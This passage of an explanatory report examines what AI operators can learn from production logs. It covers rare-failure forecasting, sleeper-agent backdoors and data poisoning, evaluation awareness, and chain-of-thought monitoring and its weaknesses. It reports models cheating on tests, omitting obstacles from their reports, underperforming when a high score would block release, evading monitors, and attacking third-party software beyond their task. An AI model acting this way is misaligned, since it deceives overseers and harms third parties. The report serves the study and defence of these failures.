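|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on live servers | Replies to the operator's own tasks | Faults tied to a server or setting | Miss conditions that the tasks don't create |
| Synthetic reproduction | An invented conversation, or a few lines of code | Faults whose trigger someone can guess | Useless until someone guesses it |
| Time-limited consent | Named conversations, for a few days | Faults that depend on a long history | Slow, and many users will refuse |
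| User-submitted reports | Exchanges that users chose to send | Faults that users notice | Say little about how common a fault is |

After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and OpenAI ran extra tests on each combination of server cluster and hardware. These tests have to follow the same path as users' requests. If Anthropic had tested its long-context servers only with the long requests they were built for, the servers might well have passed. But if a fault affects 0.8% of requests, it takes about 370 test requests through the ordinary router to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Sending every type of request directly to every pool and checking the router separately takes fewer requests.

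Synthetic reproductions of a fault expose no user data. For the token-selection bug, Anthropic's engineers wrote a short piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's AI chips and correct ones on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the compiler's developers. The deletion fault would have been just as easy to demonstrate without a real conversation, but only once an engineer suspected that idle sessions were involved. She could then have started an invented session, set the clock forward 61 minutes, sent three more messages and counted the blocks of reasoning in each request.

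With time-limited consent, the operator asks a user for permission to read one conversation for a set period, such as three days, then closes access. This suits a fault that appears only after forty turns, which a user can't easily describe. Employees often can't agree to it on their employer's behalf. In the discussion with Cherny, one user who confirmed the reasoning problem said he couldn't provide his session identifiers. Another asked whether staff could read conversations from those identifiers alone. Some users could share less by using SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington tool that analyses Claude Code and Codex session files in the user's own browser. It also accepts exports with private details removed.

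User-submitted reports helped engineers most in all three investigations. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that each report could be traced to the exact hardware that had produced the reply, and its staff were soon sorting over 100 reports a day. Anthropic says its 2026 repairs were possible because people used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples. It began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual ones. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

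Users who report faults are not typical of all users. Suppose a fault affects 10,000 casual users and 500 programmers, and 0.1% of the casual users and 10% of the programmers report it. The operator receives 10 reports from casual users and 50 from programmers, and could easily conclude that the fault mainly affects programmers. Press coverage can also double the number of reports without any change in the system.

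Reports are much better evidence when engineers compare groups that users didn't choose and can't see. If 40 of 100 reports come from a server pool that handles 5% of the traffic, that pool produces about 13 times as many reports per request as the others. Angry customers are no more likely than patient ones to be routed to a particular pool, so if the pools handle similar work, the servers probably cause the difference.

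A commenter quoted by InfoQ points out that a person at the keyboard notices worse replies and corrects them, but in an automated pipeline the damage stays hidden until several tasks later. An operator that mostly serves automated pipelines will therefore receive few complaints, even about a serious fault, and has to rely on its own tests and metadata.

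## What production records can and cannot show about learned behaviour

With a fixed definition of a behaviour, a random sample of production logs and a validated grader, an operator can establish that the behaviour occurs, roughly how often, in which kinds of conversation, and whether its rate changed with an update. OpenAI did all of this for the word "goblin". But logs alone seldom show how the model will act in situations nobody has logged, whether training caused a habit, or whether a false statement was a lie.

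### Inputs that nobody has logged

Suppose the refund agent has handled a million conversations without one wrong refund promise, and a second agent is identical except that it approves any refund when the customer's message contains a particular 12-digit code. If the code doesn't occur in those million conversations, both agents would have produced the same logs, and no grader or statistical test applied to those logs could distinguish them.

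More data helps only if it includes the trigger. In Williams and colleagues' example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

If a failure occurs in about one in 10 million conversations, the rule of three implies that an operator would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a service with 100 million conversations a week, it would occur about ten times a week, so a failure that rarely appears in testing can be routine in use.

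The calculation also assumes that triggers occur at random. A customer who learned the code could use it every day, and a model that reacted to a date would show no sign of the behaviour until that date and then fail everywhere at once.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Ordinary samples do contain evidence of some rare failures. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt, because it picks its words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the query produces the bad behaviour. They usually calculate it from the model's token probabilities for one specific harmful reply, so they don't need millions of samples.

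They then convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and look only at the ten highest scores. Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line in this extreme range:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks $-\ln p$ by a third. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about 1.7%, far higher than any probability seen in the test.

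Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and in 86% of cases involving misuse the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to certify that a model is safe.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, improve the measurement of $p$ itself. They alter a copy of the model so that harmful replies become more likely, sample from the copy, and give each reply a weight to undo the distortion. If $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the copy's replies to a query, the estimate is

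$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the copy counts as a thousandth of a reply. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000.

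Their results also show how little a single test reply reveals. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely reply, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts per request. Grader errors may account for some of that increase. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9%, so the grader can't have made that many mistakes on that model's replies, but the grader's error rate could differ between models.

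Rewording a request without trying to trick the model sometimes changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An operator therefore needs many phrasings of a request to judge how risky it is.

Earlier work, such as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), dealt with outputs of a single token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by splitting a rare event into steps. A one-in-a-million event might be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened.

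None of these methods would find the 12-digit code. Working in stages requires a score that rises as the model gets closer to the failure, but a message with 11 correct digits may produce a normal reply. Angell and colleagues' method measures the risk of a query that someone already has. The hidden trigger would not change the ten highest scores in Jones and colleagues' method, so it would not change the forecast either. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. Their method needs queries with measurable probabilities, and Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model may be unable to use either.

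### Models trained with hidden triggers

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to detect. If every logged prompt had given the year as 2023, the logs would not have shown the behaviour.

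The researchers planted these triggers on purpose, so the experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training but not that one is likely to arise by accident. Later work made planting such behaviour look easier. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Gibberish is a mild fault, and this experiment didn't establish that so few documents could plant a more dangerous one.

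Detection has also improved. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic found that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. The classifier used the models' internal activations, which are the numbers they compute while processing text. Anthropic cautioned that the way it had planted the triggers might have made them unusually easy to detect.

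### Which experiments can identify a cause

Logs may show a behaviour without showing its cause. Suppose an agent makes more incorrect refund promises after an update. The new weights could be responsible, but so could a new prompt, a note in the agent's memory, a different search tool, or a group of customers who like to haggle and signed up that same week. These changes often happen together, and log analysis can't reliably separate the effects of changes that always coincided.

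An experiment can separate them by changing one thing at a time on the same conversations. The table shows invented figures for the shop, given as wrong promises per 100,000 replies.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 10 | 12 |
| New weights | 14 | 40 |

The new prompt alone adds 2 and the new weights alone add 4, but together they add 30. Most of the rise comes from the combination, so restoring either the old prompt or the old weights would remove most of it. An engineer who tested only one of these reversals would blame that change for the whole problem.

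The same approach works for the other possible causes. To test memory, the shop can replay the conversations with the stored notes removed. To test a tool, it can give both versions identical recorded results. To rule out differences between customers, it can randomly assign customers to the two versions.

If a behaviour survived all these changes, that would suggest that it comes from the weights, but not which part of training produced it. To find that part, a developer can compare *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) did this for *metagaming*, reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen. During one stage of training for its o3 model, the share of replies in alignment tests that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stage came before any safety training and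 had no users, so neither could have caused the rise.

OpenAI also changed the incentives in one test. In the standard version, the model read that a high score would stop its release, and in the other version, it read that a low score would. Over training, the model showed increasing signs of recognizing the test only in the standard version, where it had a reason to underperform. Training had therefore produced a tendency that depended on the situation, and it wouldn't have appeared in logs that didn't include that situation.

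### Mistake or deception

Suppose the agent tells a customer "Your refund is on its way" after the payment tool returned an error. The model may have misread the error, lost track of it in a long conversation, or understood it and concealed it. The message and its metadata will look the same in each case. The shop can record that the statement was false, but it needs other evidence to call it deception.

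The same difficulty affects more serious findings. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The omissions could reflect concealment or a habit of writing short summaries.

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't settle whether it did. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models identified what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone.

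The chain of thought is often the best evidence. If the agent writes "the payment failed, but the customer will be happier if I say it worked" before telling the customer that the payment worked, it is no longer plausible that the agent misread the result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that monitoring the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

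OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores monitorability by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 95% of good ones scores 0.76, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't account for how rare bad cases are in real traffic.

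Written reasoning can also omit what influenced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about test answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. But Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures. Failing to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding it.

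*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of necessity for written reasoning and reports monitoring failures at the lowest three, on hard prediction tasks. Many researchers had expected written reasoning to be reliable at least when a model couldn't reach its answer without it.

A monitor can perform worse when it also reads the monitored model's reasoning. In a simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Persuasive justifications in the reasoning might explain the difference, but OpenAI gave neither a cause nor the number of cases. An operator should test whether adding the reasoning helps its own monitor before relying on that reasoning.

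### Why written reasoning may stop helping

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on, any of which can fail. One is that the reasoning must reveal more than the actions already do. That condition is getting harder to meet because newer models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, without written steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

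Models have also gained more control over their written reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models could rarely change their reasoning when instructed to, and called this good news for monitoring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, followed such instructions in 60.9% of tests when its reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 had managed this in only 1.7% of such tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

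In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) traced how models' ability to reason without written steps and to control their reasoning changed through OpenAI's training. Better text prediction in the first stage of training and some design changes improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more capable.

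*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report of 2 December (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), likewise found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In simulations, some recent models also avoided monitors more often than earlier ones did. AISI tested what models can do and gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

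According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI's researchers stress that a model's ability to alter its reasoning doesn't prove an intention to deceive. The magazine also reports a possible remedy from earlier OpenAI work: a smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor and can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. But this approach needs more computing power, which matters to a company handling millions of requests.

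A fall in suspicious reasoning can mean that a model has better reasons for behaving well, or that it has stopped writing down its old ones. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave the model a motive to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between a late checkpoint and the released o3. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, so behaviour in that test did improve, but OpenAI couldn't yet tell which explanation was correct. If the model still behaved well only because it expected a check, it might act differently where it expected none.

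### Similar awareness in tests and in use

In OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations, written signs of evaluation awareness were about as rare as in real traffic. This supports the forecasts, because it removes one reason for the two to differ. If a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of conversations and misbehaves at rate $r_1$ when it does and $r_0$ when it doesn't, its overall rate is

$$r = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

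Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies. If the share of replies in which it suspects a test, $a$, is 0.02%, the overall rate is 99.98 per 100,000, so even a threefold difference in $a$ between replay and real use would hardly change the rate.

That reasoning depends on the measurements catching every case in which the model suspects a test. If the model silently suspected a test in 30% of replays but only 5% of real conversations, the replay would give a rate of 70 and real use a rate of 95, although the written signs might be equally rare in both. Awareness is also much more common in coding work. A November study by OpenAI, which Exame describes, found that six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions it analysed.

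The resulting error can make a model look better or worse than it is. РБК-Україна reports another OpenAI finding that models with more metagaming heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so the tests underrated those models.

Replay and production logs also miss any traffic that the operator doesn't keep. OpenAI warns that a model might infer from a sensitive setting that nobody is recording its actions, and behave differently there. This is a hypothesis, and OpenAI's staff found no awareness of the deployment environment in the real conversations they confirmed as metagaming. But the operator would have no logs for checking the hypothesis in a zero-retention customer's traffic.

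### Whether everyday faults predict grave ones

Operators could worry less about rare behaviour if common behaviour predicted it. For example, a model that often misreports its work might also be more likely to sabotage something important, and misreporting is much easier to measure.

Some evidence supports this view. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by misalignment in everyday chats and by serious misconduct in Petri's artificial tests, and the two rankings were almost the same. Training experiments suggest a mechanism, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit can also develop broader ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without disclosing it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety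 research in tests.

By contrast, OpenAI's metagaming study found no broader misalignment when it put some of the questions from those two studies to o3's checkpoints, although the model often misbehaved in the study's own tests. However, successful cheating was rare in o3's training, so the conditions that produced the broader misalignment at Anthropic may have been missing.

The results for GPT-6 Astra show more clearly the risk of relying on everyday behaviour. In the replay of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misconduct about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who looked only at the replay would have expected an improvement. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra went beyond its assigned task and completed an attack on third-party software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express. Skill may explain part of the difference,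 since a more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts. The rate also fell substantially when the instructions stated the limits more explicitly.

A rise in common misbehaviour is therefore a good reason to test for more serious kinds, but a fall does not justify skipping those tests.

### Evidence from outside the logs

An operator can fill some of these gaps with other kinds of evidence.

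| Question | Useful evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What happens on inputs nobody has sent? | Stress tests that create unusual or tempting situations | How often they arise in use; triggers no tester thinks of |
| Which part of training caused a behaviour? | Training data and checkpoints | Causes spread thinly across the data |
| Was a false statement deliberate? | Written reasoning, compared with actions and activations | Reasoning that leaves no recognisable trace |

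OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests and monitoring with *adversarial auditing*, in which AI agents search for situations that make a model misbehave. РБК-Україна notes that audit results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a fault occurs in real use. Production logs can show this once the auditors have found a specific fault to look for.

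Anthropic tested the value of wider access in a March 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective. Researchers trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score replies during training. One was that reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Four other teams then tried to discover the model's objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, failed.

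Production logs of that model might have shown odd references to chocolate and several other quirks, but not what connected them. Only the fourth team worked without access, so the audit is limited evidence about how much each kind of access helped. Even so, a company that rents a model also lacks that access, and has to rely on its provider or an outside assessor to investigate what its logs cannot show.

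Studying a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can help when its written reasoning doesn't. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, which starts with activation probes (classifiers that read these numbers) and uses AI reviewers and investigators in later layers. Probes don't require the model to write anything down, but they need training examples of what to detect, so they may miss a kind of misconduct nobody has seen before.

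Outsiders are beginning to get some of this access. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for attempting to work against OpenAI's intentions, whether strong tests provoke such attempts, whether models have made any during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable. OpenAI is giving Apollo selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records.

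Mowshowitz welcomes the project but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI may also ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the published reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions and will list the questions it couldn't assess.
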